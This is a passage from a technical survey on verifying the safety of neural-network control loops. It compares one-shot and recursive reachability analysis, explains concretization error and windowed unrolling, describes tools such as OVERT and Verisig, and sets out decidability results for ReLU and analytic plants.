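| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
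| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The verified steps are the largest number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every initial state. The two baseline columns sometimes refer to different methods. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million initial states, and their controllers stayed safe in every run for the full 500 steps.

In lane following, the verified controller's reward was 44% lower than the best baseline's. The reward at each step depends on how close the car is to the lane's center, the right direction and a target speed, so the verified controller kept much less closely to these targets. Wu and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the large penalty they added for unsafe states in this task may have made the controller overly cautious.

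The proofs cover short periods. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. The 3D quadrotor also shows the limits of input splitting. Wu and colleagues stopped splitting at a cell size of 0.025 for lane following, where a full grid would have 12,800 cells, and at 0.00625 for the 3D quadrotor, where a full grid would have more than 10¹⁶. The method avoids building the full grid by first splitting the variables that appear in the safety constraints.

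### How much came from the training

Wu and colleagues compared controllers on the same tasks with the same kind of verifier, so the longer horizons must come mainly from how they produced the controllers. But a controller can fail verification either because it is unsafe or because the bounds are too loose, and the sampled runs help distinguish these causes.

In sampling, one baseline 2D quadrotor controller for fixed obstacles was safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of the initial set, but the verifier could not certify any of the set. With moving obstacles, the same happened to four of the five baselines. Loose bounds account for nearly all of this gap between sampled and certified safety, and the new training method closed it. But sampling also found some failures for every baseline within the horizon that the new controllers achieved, so no verifier could have certified those baselines over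 the whole initial set for that long.

For lane following, the baselines could prove safety from every initial state for only 7 or 8 steps, but the best of them was verified for 80 steps on 99.8% of the initial set. Comparing 80 steps with 8 therefore overstates the difference for most initial states.

Using several controllers also accounts for part of the result. Lane following needed one controller, vehicle avoidance needed two, and the 2D quadrotor needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. A single controller could be verified on 97.6% of the initial set with fixed obstacles, 96.9% with moving obstacles, and 74.7% in the 3D task. Each baseline had only one controller, so the comparison on these tasks reflects the number of controllers as well as the training method.

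The verifier still contributes to the result, because the training depends on it. A MILP or SMT solver can return a verdict, but gradient descent can't use a verdict. Bound propagation produces a number that changes smoothly enough to train on and is fast enough to compute in every round. Li and colleagues report a cleaner comparison of training methods on a separate stability problem for a 2D quadrotor. A model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

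The small dynamics networks also helped because, with only 12 to 32 ReLUs per step, they add few unstable neurons to the loop. The proofs apply to these networks, and Wu and colleagues do not bound how far the networks depart from the equations they approximate.

### Later results

Shen and Chou (2026) also apply this kind of training to the dynamics network. They minimize the usual prediction error plus a penalty on the width of the computed reachable sets. The penalty made the reachable sets much smaller and the predictions only slightly less accurate across 1,000 random initial sets for a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object.

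Training the plant model in this way is risky because, while the controller can be changed to make the loop easier to verify, the model has to match the real system. If nearby states spread apart in reality, a model trained to keep them together could produce reachable sets that are small but wrong. Shen and Chou compared their sets with samples from the true dynamics and found them close in size. This is reassuring for those tasks, but it doesn't bound the model's error.

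In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) account for model error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set a margin likely to cover new ones. They run the real system and the learned model from the same initial states and find margins that should cover the error at every step in 90% of trajectories. They then predict trajectories from 2,000 new initial states and count how many stay safe with the margins added.

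On a cart-pole, this gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while no baseline gave one beyond 20. But the guarantee is a probability for a randomly chosen initial state, not a proof for every state in a set. With the paper's settings, that probability can be at most about 83%, even if all 2,000 predicted trajectories are safe.

Ma and colleagues also found that two baselines had long verified horizons on quadrotor tasks because they had learned to keep the drone almost still. These baselines earned almost no reward, so a verified horizon means little without a measure of task performance.

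## Verifying many steps at once or one at a time

To save GPU memory, Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into stretches and passed only a box of states from each stretch to the next. Users of any verifier have to decide where to make such cuts. In one-shot analysis there are none: the verifier bounds the state at step t by analyzing the unrolled network g^t over the whole initial set. In recursive analysis there is a cut after every step: the verifier bounds one step, and the resulting set becomes the initial set for the next. If V(f, S) is the set that a verifier returns for a network f with inputs in S, then

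one-shot: X̂_t = V(g^t, X₀)

recursive: X̂_{t+1} = V(g, X̂_t), starting from X̂₀ = X₀.

Both methods are sound, and recursive analysis never has to handle a network larger than g. But each cut replaces everything known about the state x_t with a simple set, usually a box. This is called concretization. The box contains states that the loop can't reach, and the next step's analysis includes them. Chen and colleagues call the resulting looseness concretization error. Other papers call the two methods symbolic and concrete reachability, and call the compounding of errors the wrapping effect.

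### A rotating box

Suppose a loop has two state variables, p and q, and rotates the state by 45 degrees at every step:

p⁺ = (p − q)/√2, q⁺ = (p + q)/√2.

This system behaves much like a mass on a frictionless spring, with p as its position and q as its velocity, suitably scaled. The initial set is the box [−1, 1]². The loop has no ReLUs, so a verifier can bound each step exactly, and any looseness comes from using boxes.

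After one step the square stands on one of its corners, and the smallest box around it has half-width √2. This box has twice the area of the square, and its corner (√2, √2) is not a reachable state. The next step moves that corner to (0, 2), so the next box has half-width 2. The largest value of p⁺ over a box of half-width r is (r + r)/√2, so every step multiplies the half-width by √2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
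|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, recursive | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 16 |
| Half-width, one-shot | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Two steps make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, and eight steps make a full turn. If states with p above 3 are unsafe, one-shot analysis proves the loop safe at every step, while recursive analysis fails to prove it safe at step 4.

One-shot analysis helps here only if the verifier keeps linear relationships from one step to the next. Plain interval propagation doesn't, so it gives 16 on the unrolled loop too. The running example doesn't show the problem because it has only one state variable. A continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so enclosing the exact set in a box after each step loses nothing.

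### When one-shot bounds are never looser

Chen and colleagues prove that, for a large class of verifiers they call separable, one-shot analysis gives bounds at least as tight as those from analyzing one step at a time. They also show that for some other verifiers the one-shot bounds can be looser, even though one-shot analysis uses more information.

The theorem requires the verifier's bound to be the solution of an optimization problem. The variables are the values of all the nodes in the network, and the objective is a linear function of the output, such as c·x_T. Each node has a constraint that links its value to the values of its inputs. The constraint may be exact or relaxed, and it may use auxiliary variables, like the binary δ in the MILP encoding of a ReLU. The verifier is separable if no two nodes share an auxiliary variable.

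A MILP verifier qualifies because every ReLU has its own δ. A verifier that uses the linear relaxation also qualifies, since each ReLU has its own triangle, with no auxiliary variable. Backward bound propagation qualifies because its answer is exactly the solution of a linear program in which each unstable ReLU lies between its chord and its lower line, even though it doesn't call an optimizer. Complete verifiers for ReLU networks, such as Reluplex, qualify because their answers agree with the MILP's.

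The theorem also assumes that both analyses bound the state in the same fixed directions c₁, …, c_N. For boxes, these are the positive and negative directions of each state variable.

The proof starts with any solution that satisfies the one-shot constraints and considers its state x_t at an intermediate step t. The recursive analysis computed its set X̂_t from the same constraints up to step t, so x_t lies in X̂_t. The rest of the solution satisfies the constraints for the later steps, so the recursive analysis allows it too. The recursive problem therefore allows everything the one-shot problem allows, and possibly more, so its maximum can't be lower and its minimum can't be higher. Applying this argument at each cut proves that, with a separable verifier, the one-shot set always lies inside the recursive one.

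The proof assumes that each neuron has the same constraint in both analyses, but real tools compute the neurons' input ranges separately in each. The result still holds for the MILP and the triangle relaxation, because the same argument shows that the one-shot ranges are at least as narrow as the step-by-step ranges, and a narrower range only tightens the constraint. With backward propagation, though, a tool may use a heuristic to choose the slopes α from the ranges. The two analyses may then use different slopes, so the theorem no longer rules out a looser one-shot bound.

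### A verifier that does better with cuts

The counterexample in the paper uses forward bound propagation, which works from the initial state toward the output. It bounds every node above and below by linear functions of the initial state, computing each node's bounds from those of its inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. The one-shot boxes were tighter than the recursive ones with backward propagation, but looser after only two steps with forward propagation.

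The running example shows how this can happen. With α = 0.5, forward propagation bounds the first state x₁ by two flat lines, at 0 and 1. The controller's second neuron is always on, so its output r₁ equals x₁ and has the same two lines. The input to the plant's next neuron is x₁ − 2r₁ + 1. Forward propagation doesn't keep track of the fact that x₁ and r₁ are equal, so it bounds this input from above using the upper line for x₁ and the lower line for r₁. This gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the upper bound on x₂ is also 2.

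If we cut the loop after the first step, x₁ becomes an input with range [0, 1]. The lines are now functions of x₁, and both lines for r₁ equal x₁. The expression simplifies to 1 − x₁, which is at most 1, the true limit. The cut discards the connection between x₁ and the initial state but restores the one between x₁ and r₁, which matters more here. Backward propagation would keep both connections.

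### The cart-pole test

To measure the difference on a larger loop, Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate a cart-pole under an existing controller. The network maps the four state variables to their values one step later, so it represents both the controller and the plant. The test therefore covers unrolling but not joining two networks. In the initial set, the pole leans between about 6 and 10 degrees from upright, and the cart's position varies by 20 centimeters.

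With the triangle relaxation and a linear programming solver, the recursive boxes quickly became too loose to be useful, and the researchers plotted only eight steps of them. The one-shot boxes remained informative for all 30 steps. For eight steps, the one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds, 52 times as long as the recursive analysis, which took 3.1 seconds.

Unrolling can't compensate for a weak relaxation. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used backward propagation on a plant model with a learned residual, and both analyses became too loose after three steps.

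They suggest unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow, because unrolling more steps takes longer but gives tighter bounds.

### Unrolling a loop with a camera in it

Cai and colleagues tested unrolling on loops in which an image generator replaces the camera. To unroll m steps, they compute which grid cells the loop can reach after 1, 2, …, m steps, then restart the analysis from the cells for step m. Restarting from whole cells is coarser than restarting from boxes fitted to the reachable set.

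For the taxiing aircraft, unrolling helps within two steps. When the networks and plant are analyzed separately, an aircraft starting in a single cell could be in any of 55 cells after two steps. Joint analysis reduces this to 40 cells when done one step at a time, and to 25 with both steps unrolled. Unrolling also allowed a coarser grid. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the researchers could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway only by unrolling two steps.

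Cai and colleagues' second system is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance to the vehicle, up to 60 meters, and the car's speed, up to 30 meters per second. They divided this state space into a 100 by 100 grid of cells. The equations of motion are linear, so they could add them to the image generator and the controller as one more layer and bound the whole network with α,β-CROWN. They also ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find cells that are certainly unsafe.

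| Controller updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 20 updates per second, the one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 meters from the obstacle and barely moving. Each cell is 0.6 meters long. In the slowest row of cells, the car's speed is at most 0.3 meters per second, so it moves at most 1.5 centimeters per step. But the computed set then overlaps the next cell, and the next step starts from a set that includes all of that cell. The computed set therefore advances one cell per step and reaches the obstacle in about five seconds, while the real car would move at most 1.5 meters in that time.

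Updating the controller less often makes the car slightly harder to control, and simulation finds more unsafe cells. It also means fewer restarts per second of driving, so the analysis can settle many more cells. Because this changes the system itself, it is an option only if less frequent updates are acceptable.

The computing time added by unrolling depended heavily on the verifier. For the braking system at 10 updates per second, the total rose from 125 hours for one step to 169 for two and 374 for three. With a larger image generator and controller that include transformer layers, it rose from 2,631 hours for one step to 3,609 for three. For the aircraft, where Cai and colleagues used exact star sets, it rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 for two. These totals are only a rough guide because they combine machines with different hardware. Each unrolled step also adds the generator's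 latent variables as new inputs, two for the aircraft and four for the car.

### Windows of several steps

Cai and colleagues compromise between the two extremes by unrolling k steps, concretizing, and unrolling the next k steps from the resulting set. Chang and colleagues analyzed a cart-pole for 25 steps by going one step at a time, whereas their one-shot queries timed out beyond 10 steps. *OVERT* mixes one-step and multi-step queries on a hand-chosen schedule, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) does the same when computing which states can lead to a target set.

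A longer window can give looser bounds. In the rotating loop, windows of two steps give the exact answer because each window is a quarter turn. Windows of three steps put cuts at steps 3 and 6, where the boxes have half-widths √2 and 2, and the half-width after eight steps is 2. With a separable verifier, removing a cut never loosens the bounds, but moving one can. Going from windows of two steps to windows of four therefore can't loosen the bounds, because it only removes cuts.

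In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) choose the window length automatically from a time budget. Their algorithm starts with one-shot queries of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. After each query, it estimates whether a longer one would leave enough time to finish the horizon. If not, it covers the remaining steps in windows of about the length it has reached. Starting with one-shot queries keeps the early sets tight, which matters because later steps can amplify any early error.

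They tested this with MILP queries on loops whose plants have known equations. In one loop, a network with 100 hidden neurons steers a car. They compared the volume of the computed boxes, summed over all steps, with the volume of the boxes around a million simulated runs.

| Method | Ratio of volumes | Ratio of widths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 1.88 | 10 s |
| Schedule chosen by hand | 4.90 | 1.31 | 400 s |
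| Automatic windows | 3.89 | 1.28 | 117 s |

The one-step boxes look worse when compared by volume than by width, because volume multiplies the errors in the separate state variables. The algorithm is a heuristic, and Sidrane and Tumova found that a larger budget occasionally gave looser sets.

A loose box does no harm if it is far from the unsafe set. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, therefore compute one-step boxes until one touches the unsafe set. They then recompute that box with a multi-step query from an earlier set, preferably one they have already tightened, at most a fixed number of steps back. If the box still touches the unsafe set, they recompute a chain of windows starting from the initial set. If that fails too, the result is inconclusive.

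They compared this with other methods on two loops with known equations. In one, a network drives a point mass along a line toward a target. In the other, a network steers a robot with three state variables around two circular obstacles.

| Method | Point mass, 30 steps | Robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, with the initial set split | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| One-shot | 29.4 s | out of memory |
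| Windows on a fixed schedule | 1.8 s, safety not proved | 9.7 s, safety not proved |
| Windows only where needed | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the robot, splitting meant cutting the initial set into 648 pieces, which required 33,696 one-step calculations and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. The researchers found the number of pieces by trial and error. The fixed schedule took about as long as the researchers' method but used its multi-step queries in the wrong places. The researchers' method should have a smaller advantage when the loop stays close to the unsafe set for most of the horizon, because most boxes then have to be recomputed.

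Akinwande and colleagues also begin with one-step boxes and switch to a joint analysis when a box fails the safety check. The joint analysis relaxes the plant's equations and the controller's neurons over the ranges given by these boxes. If the joint bound is still too loose, they can split the set of states at an intermediate step as well as the initial set. Each piece needs its own boxes for the later steps, because a relaxation computed for one piece holds only for trajectories that pass through it. On two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing intermediate splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

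### Better shapes between steps

The user can also lose less precision at each cut by limiting the state in more directions. In the rotating loop, adding limits on p + q and p − q to those on p and q gives eight inequalities. These describe both the original square and the square standing on its corner exactly, so recursive analysis has no error at any step. In Chen and colleagues' oscillator network, the gap between recursive and one-shot bounds also shrank when they used eight inequalities instead of the four that define a box. We know which directions to add in the rotating loop, but Chen and colleagues consider finding good directions for systems with many state variables an open problem.

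Rotation also affects the benchmark results of Akinwande and colleagues. Their tool stores each set as a box, while the toolbox CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set. On a unicycle whose heading changes as it moves, CORA proved the property in 13 seconds and their tool in 79. CORA was also faster on two navigation tasks in which the set rotates, and Akinwande and colleagues think the boxes are probably why. But CORA failed on two larger systems, with six and twelve state variables, that their tool could handle.

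Shen and Chou pass affine sets from one step to the next. They write the state as

x = c + Az + r,

where z ranges over a fixed box that represents the initial set, c is a vector, A is a matrix and r is a remainder that can lie anywhere in a small box. For the next step, they apply CROWN to the network with z and r as its inputs, and require the lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. The shared slope in z becomes the new matrix A. The gap between the bounds, together with the effect of the old remainder, becomes the new remainder. Only the remainder loses its correlations. In the rotating loop the remainder stays at zero and A is simply the rotation so far, so the sets are exact.

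Shen and Chou compared passing affine sets from one step to the next with running CROWN jointly over all the steps. They used a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, a horizon of ten steps, and 128 random initial sets. Passing affine sets was about 100 times faster and gave only slightly looser bounds. Each of its CROWN passes covers three hidden layers, while the joint analysis goes back through as many as 30. Some of the speed difference may come from the implementation, since Shen and Chou wrote their tool specifically to run fast in parallel on a graphics processor.

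The network in this benchmark had random weights and received a fixed sequence of control inputs, so there was no controller in the loop. A trained controller could make the sets shrink, but the affine sets would also have to preserve the correlation between its outputs and the state. Shen and Chou tested longer horizons with a trained quadrotor model, again with planned inputs. The model's three state variables are the quadrotor's position coordinates. The median volume of the computed sets rose from 1.32 times the volume found by dense sampling at the original horizon to 1.89 times at a horizon five times as long.

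## What a piecewise-linear loop gains over an analytic plant

Engineers sometimes train a ReLU network to imitate a plant whose equations they already know. Akintunde and colleagues did this for a pendulum, and Wu and colleagues for cars and quadrotors. An analytic plant, meaning one given by equations, usually contains sines, products or quotients that a verifier has to approximate. A loop of two ReLU networks has no such terms, so a verifier can treat it exactly, an algorithm can always settle whether it is safe over a fixed horizon, and one tool can handle the controller and the plant together. All these advantages have limits, and an engineer who has the equations can often get most of the benefit without training a dynamics network.

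### Exactness and the sine

A MILP can describe a ReLU loop exactly, using one binary variable for each unstable ReLU. It can't describe a sine exactly, because linear constraints with binary variables can represent only shapes with flat sides.

The approximation can still be very good. Suppose we split the interval [−π, π] into k equal pieces and join the points on the sine curve with straight lines. On a piece of width h, the line differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative. For a sine, the second derivative is never larger than 1 in size. Since h = 2π/k, the error is at most

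(2π/k)²/8 = π²/(2k²) ≈ 4.9/k².

Ten pieces give an error of at most 0.05, and a hundred give at most 0.0005. A continuous function with k linear pieces needs k − 1 ReLUs, one for each change of slope, so the ten-piece version adds nine ReLUs.

In *OVERT*'s test pendulum, the angular velocity update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so approximating the sine with ten linear pieces puts the new velocity off by at most 0.01. This limit is proven, so it can serve directly as the bound on the disturbance w_t, whereas a trained network comes with no such limit.

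Many loops also use only a small part of the curve. The cart-pole fails if the pole tips more than 12 degrees, and up to that angle sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.002, so a single straight line is enough.

### Enclosing known equations

OVERT applies this idea to any plant whose equations use standard functions. It first breaks the equations into simple steps and gives each intermediate result its own variable. For sin(x² + y), the steps are v₁ = x², v₂ = v₁ + y and v₃ = sin v₂. Every nonlinear step is now a function of one variable. (Products and quotients become sums and differences of logarithms inside an exponential.)

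OVERT then replaces each nonlinear equation with two inequalities, such as

L(v₂) ≤ v₃ ≤ U(v₂),

where L and U are piecewise linear. Where a function curves upward, its chords lie above it and its tangents lie below it. Where it curves downward, the two swap. OVERT splits the function where the curvature changes sign and uses chords on one side and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For chords, the condition is that the curve's slope at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining the two neighboring breakpoints:

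f′(x_i) = (f(x_{i+1}) − f(x_{i−1})) / (x_{i+1} − x_{i−1}).

If the numerical routine misses the best positions, the chords are slightly looser but still valid.

The bounds are sums of max and min terms, which a MILP can encode with binary variables, much as it encodes ReLUs. Each bound holds only over a particular interval, so OVERT needs the range of every variable at every step. It gets these ranges from one-step reachable sets, even when the final query covers many steps at once.

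The enclosed loop over-approximates the real one, so a safety proof holds for the original equations, but a reported failure may be spurious. Any failure reported for a ReLU loop is a real failure of the model, but it may not occur in the plant. In either case, the user should simulate the plant to check any reported failure.

*OVERT* and *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) object to replacing the plant with a ReLU network because a proof about the network need not hold for the plant.

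The OVERT paper compared its tool with NNV and the SMT solver dReal on two loops, giving each tool a 12-hour limit. One loop was a pendulum whose controller had two hidden layers of 25 neurons. The other was a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, whose controller had three hidden layers of 25 neurons.

| Loop | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, search for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
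| Pendulum, 25 steps | no answer | 483 s, safety not proved | 99 s | 77 s |
| Cart on a spring, 15 steps | 12,655 s | no answer | 232 s | 79 s |

Where only a time is given, the tool proved safety. On the pendulum, NNV's sets were up to 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's during the first 20 steps. On the cart, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NNV because it did not support discrete-time plants when used this way, and the OVERT researchers had to add that support.

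The last two columns differ because computing a reachable box requires the minimum and maximum of every state variable, while searching for a failure requires only a yes or no. For the cart with a controller of three layers of 100 neurons, computing the boxes took more than 18 hours and searching for a failure took less than nine minutes. The reachable sets can be used to answer other questions, though. For a car that should have reached a parking area within ten steps, the computed sets missed the area at every step, which proves that the controller never gets the car there within that limit.

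OVERT used enough linear pieces to keep the relative error below 2%. Adding pieces did not immediately make the MILPs harder to solve, and the number of binary variables from the controller had a much larger effect. This weakens the case for training a network to replace known equations, because a few well-placed pieces per sine add little to the solver's work, while a dynamics network adds whole layers of neurons at every step.

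### What an algorithm can always settle

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always reaches the right answer in finite time. For a fixed horizon in discrete time, the answer depends on the functions in the loop:

| Functions in the loop | Can an algorithm always settle safety? |
|---|---|
| ReLUs and affine functions | Yes; the problem is NP-complete |
| Also polynomials | Yes, but general methods can take time exponential in the number of variables |
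| Also exponentials, sigmoid or tanh | Yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Also sines over an unlimited range | No |

One could check a ReLU loop by solving a linear program for each on-off pattern. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses these patterns to repair a gap in the usual proof that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. The earlier proof took a failing input as the certificate, without showing that some failing input has a short description. The repaired proof instead uses an on-off pattern, which is always short and leaves a linear program that is easy to solve.

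The difficulty of verifying a loop depends partly on the horizon. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, applied repeatedly to their own output. Reachability is NP-complete if a horizon of T steps adds T to the problem size, as it does when we unroll the loop. If we write T in binary, so that a million steps take only 20 digits, the problem is NEXP-complete and therefore provably outside NP. A piecewise-linear loop guarantees that reachability can be decided, but the computation may take impractically long.

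Verification is decidable for polynomial plants because Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable. ReLUs can be expressed in the same arithmetic. However, each time step adds variables, and computation time grows exponentially with their number, so general methods are practical only for very small loops.

Sigmoid networks are a harder case because their neurons contain exponentials. Ivanov and colleagues prove that reachability for these networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. They don't need the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, provided the inputs lie in intervals and certain exponentials of the biases and interval limits are rational. A change of variables then turns the exponentials into powers, leaving a polynomial problem. This method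 doesn't work with a second hidden layer, because the first layer's outputs appear inside new exponentials.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. They show that an algorithm that always settles verification for these networks exists if and only if one exists for deciding statements in real arithmetic with exponentials. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter exists, and the question was still open when the paper was written. Replacing a plant's equations with a tanh network therefore gives up the known equations without gaining a known guarantee that verification will reach an answer.

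Sines can make the problem undecidable because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Formulas with an unrestricted sine can therefore express that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide all such statements. The proof needs sines of arbitrarily large numbers, which don't arise when a pendulum starts in a bounded set and runs for a fixed number of steps, so it does not show that the pendulum's safety problem is undecidable.

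*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) goes further and states that closed-loop safety is undecidable whenever the plant is nonlinear, whatever the controller. However, it considers continuous-time plants. In discrete time with a fixed horizon, safety is decidable for nonlinear polynomial plants.

If a small tolerance is acceptable, most of these distinctions matter little in practice. dReal looks for a failure after loosening every constraint by a small number δ. If it finds none, the original loop is safe, but a failure it does find may disappear under the original constraints. Ivanov and colleagues note that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable in this sense. Isac and colleagues cite a related result that reachability with an error tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. An engineer who wants to know whether a pole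 stays within 12 degrees will rarely care whether the answer changes at 12.0001. For such a question, decidability is a weak reason to choose a ReLU plant, and running time matters far more.

### Without a fixed horizon

An answer is no longer guaranteed when we ask whether a loop can *ever* reach a state. *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives a theorem by C. Moore about piecewise affine maps of the plane with rational coefficients. No algorithm can decide, for every such map and every starting point, whether repeatedly applying the map eventually reaches the origin. This holds even with only two state variables, no disturbance, and an exactly known starting point.

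Reachability is also undecidable for ReLU networks, even though, unlike Moore's maps, they can't jump at the border between two regions. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for loops with a trivial plant, a single initial state and a controller with whole-number weights. A controller with three inputs and outputs and six hidden layers is enough, as is one with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs is not fixed. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves the same result with four neurons per layer.

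Proofs of this kind make the loop imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The digits of a state variable hold the machine's memory. A piecewise-linear function can shift these digits by multiplying or dividing the variable, and can read the leading digit by comparing the variable with a few thresholds. The loop reaches the target set if and only if the machine reaches a particular final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether that will happen.

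These theorems rule out a method that works for every loop, but they still allow proofs for particular loops, such as the running example, whose reachable set stops changing after the first step.

### Real numbers and floating point

"Exact" also refers to a network that computes with real numbers. In the running example, a complete verifier can prove that x₂ = |x₀| for every starting state in [−1, 1]. But running the loop in double precision from x₀ = 0.1 gives x₂ = 0.09999999999999998, because subtracting 0.1 from 1 loses a few digits that the next step can't recover.

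The difference matters only if the safety margin is just as small, and the user can account for it in the disturbance w_t. OVERT moves every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small ε, so that rounding errors in computing the bounds don't cut off part of the true curve. This shift covers rounding errors in the plant's bounds but not in the controller's arithmetic.

OVERT also builds its reachable boxes from the dual bound, which is the solver's proven limit on the optimum, instead of the best value found so far. This reduces the risk from rounding but doesn't remove it, because the solver computes the dual bound in floating point too.

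### One tool for the whole loop

With a ReLU plant, any ReLU network verifier can analyze the whole loop. This advantage mattered more when most verifiers accepted little besides affine layers and ReLUs. It still matters for exact star-set methods and Reluplex-style SMT solvers, but current bound-propagation tools accept many more operations. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN supports trigonometric functions, products, division, exponentials, logarithms, powers and square roots.

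For a sine, the tool needs one line above the curve and one below it. Between 0 and π the curve bends downward, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line. Between −π and 0 the curve bends upward, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If the range includes both positive and negative angles, both lines are tangents. On [0, π/2], with the tangent at the midpoint, the two lines are up to 0.26 apart. If we split the range in half and draw new lines for each half, the largest gap falls to 0.07.

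A ReLU relaxation becomes exact once splitting has made the neuron stable. Relaxing a sine always leaves some gap, but the gap shrinks with the square of the input range, so halving the range repeatedly makes it negligible.

Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can handle many of the problems that dReal handles, and scales much better. Even if it didn't scale better, the operations it supports would remove one reason to train a dynamics network, because an engineer can write the plant's equations in PyTorch next to the controller and verify the combined graph. This sometimes takes care; for example, a tangent gave Cai and colleagues an infinite bound.

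Ivanov and colleagues get a single tool in the opposite way, by turning the controller into differential equations. The derivative of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input v, they define q(t) = σ(tv), which starts at 0.5 when t = 0 and satisfies

dq/dt = v q(1 − q).

For a sigmoid σ, the function σ(tv) solves a differential equation in t and equals the neuron's output, σ(v), at t = 1. A tool for differential equations can therefore follow the controller layer by layer and then continue with the plant. Verisig uses Flow*, which encloses solutions in Taylor expansions.

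One study verified a neural controller for an underpowered car in a valley without having to replace the cosine in the car's equations with a network. The controller was a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The study divided the initial positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car climbs the hill in at most 112 steps with a reward of at least 90. This took about three hours. The proof failed for the last interval, where the property was false: a simulation from the interval's far end earned a reward of only 88. The 112-step horizon is long compared with most MILP results.

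Ivanov and colleagues also timed Flow* against a MILP that replaces each sigmoid with linear pieces, using single sigmoid networks of two to ten layers. The MILP was faster for small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with depth, while Flow*'s grew linearly. This matters for closed loops because every unrolled step adds layers.

### Learned formulas

When the plant is unknown, there are no equations to enclose, so a model has to be learned, but it doesn't have to be a network. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* presents VELM, which learns the plant as a formula. It does this by symbolic regression, which searches expressions built from arithmetic, sines and cosines for one that fits the recorded data. The model it learned for a cart-pole includes θ⁺ = θ + 0.02ω, where ω is the pole's angular velocity.

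Wang and Zhu argue that analytic formulas suit reachability analysis over long horizons, while neural models accumulate large over-approximation errors. This is plausible for Flow*, the tool they use, because Taylor expansions approximate short smooth formulas well and ReLUs badly. The claim is less convincing for neural models in general, since an exact MILP accumulates no over-approximation error across the steps it covers, although it may take too long to solve.

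VELM uses the formula to keep a robot safe while it learns. It approximates the neural controller with a linear one whose coefficients change at each time step, and trains the linear controller until Flow* proves it safe on the learned model. The neural controller may act as long as the robot's next state stays inside the verified sets. Otherwise the linear controller takes over. To allow for model error, VELM adds a margin equal to the largest error in the recorded data. The margin may be too small for states the robot has not visited, so the guarantee for the real system is only probabilistic.

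Across ten tasks, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, a method that learns a neural model, linearizes it and looks about five steps ahead. On the cart-pole, VELM overrode the neural controller 12% of the time and SPICE 81%. The two methods differ in their controllers, horizons and safety checks as well as in their models, so the results favor VELM as a whole but show little about how much the formula contributed. Wang and Zhu verify only the linear controller, because they consider loops with neural controllers too hard to verify directly.

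### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have verified the same plant both as equations and as a ReLU network, with the same controller, initial set and verifier. Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate a known oscillator, but they used the network to compare ways of analyzing it.

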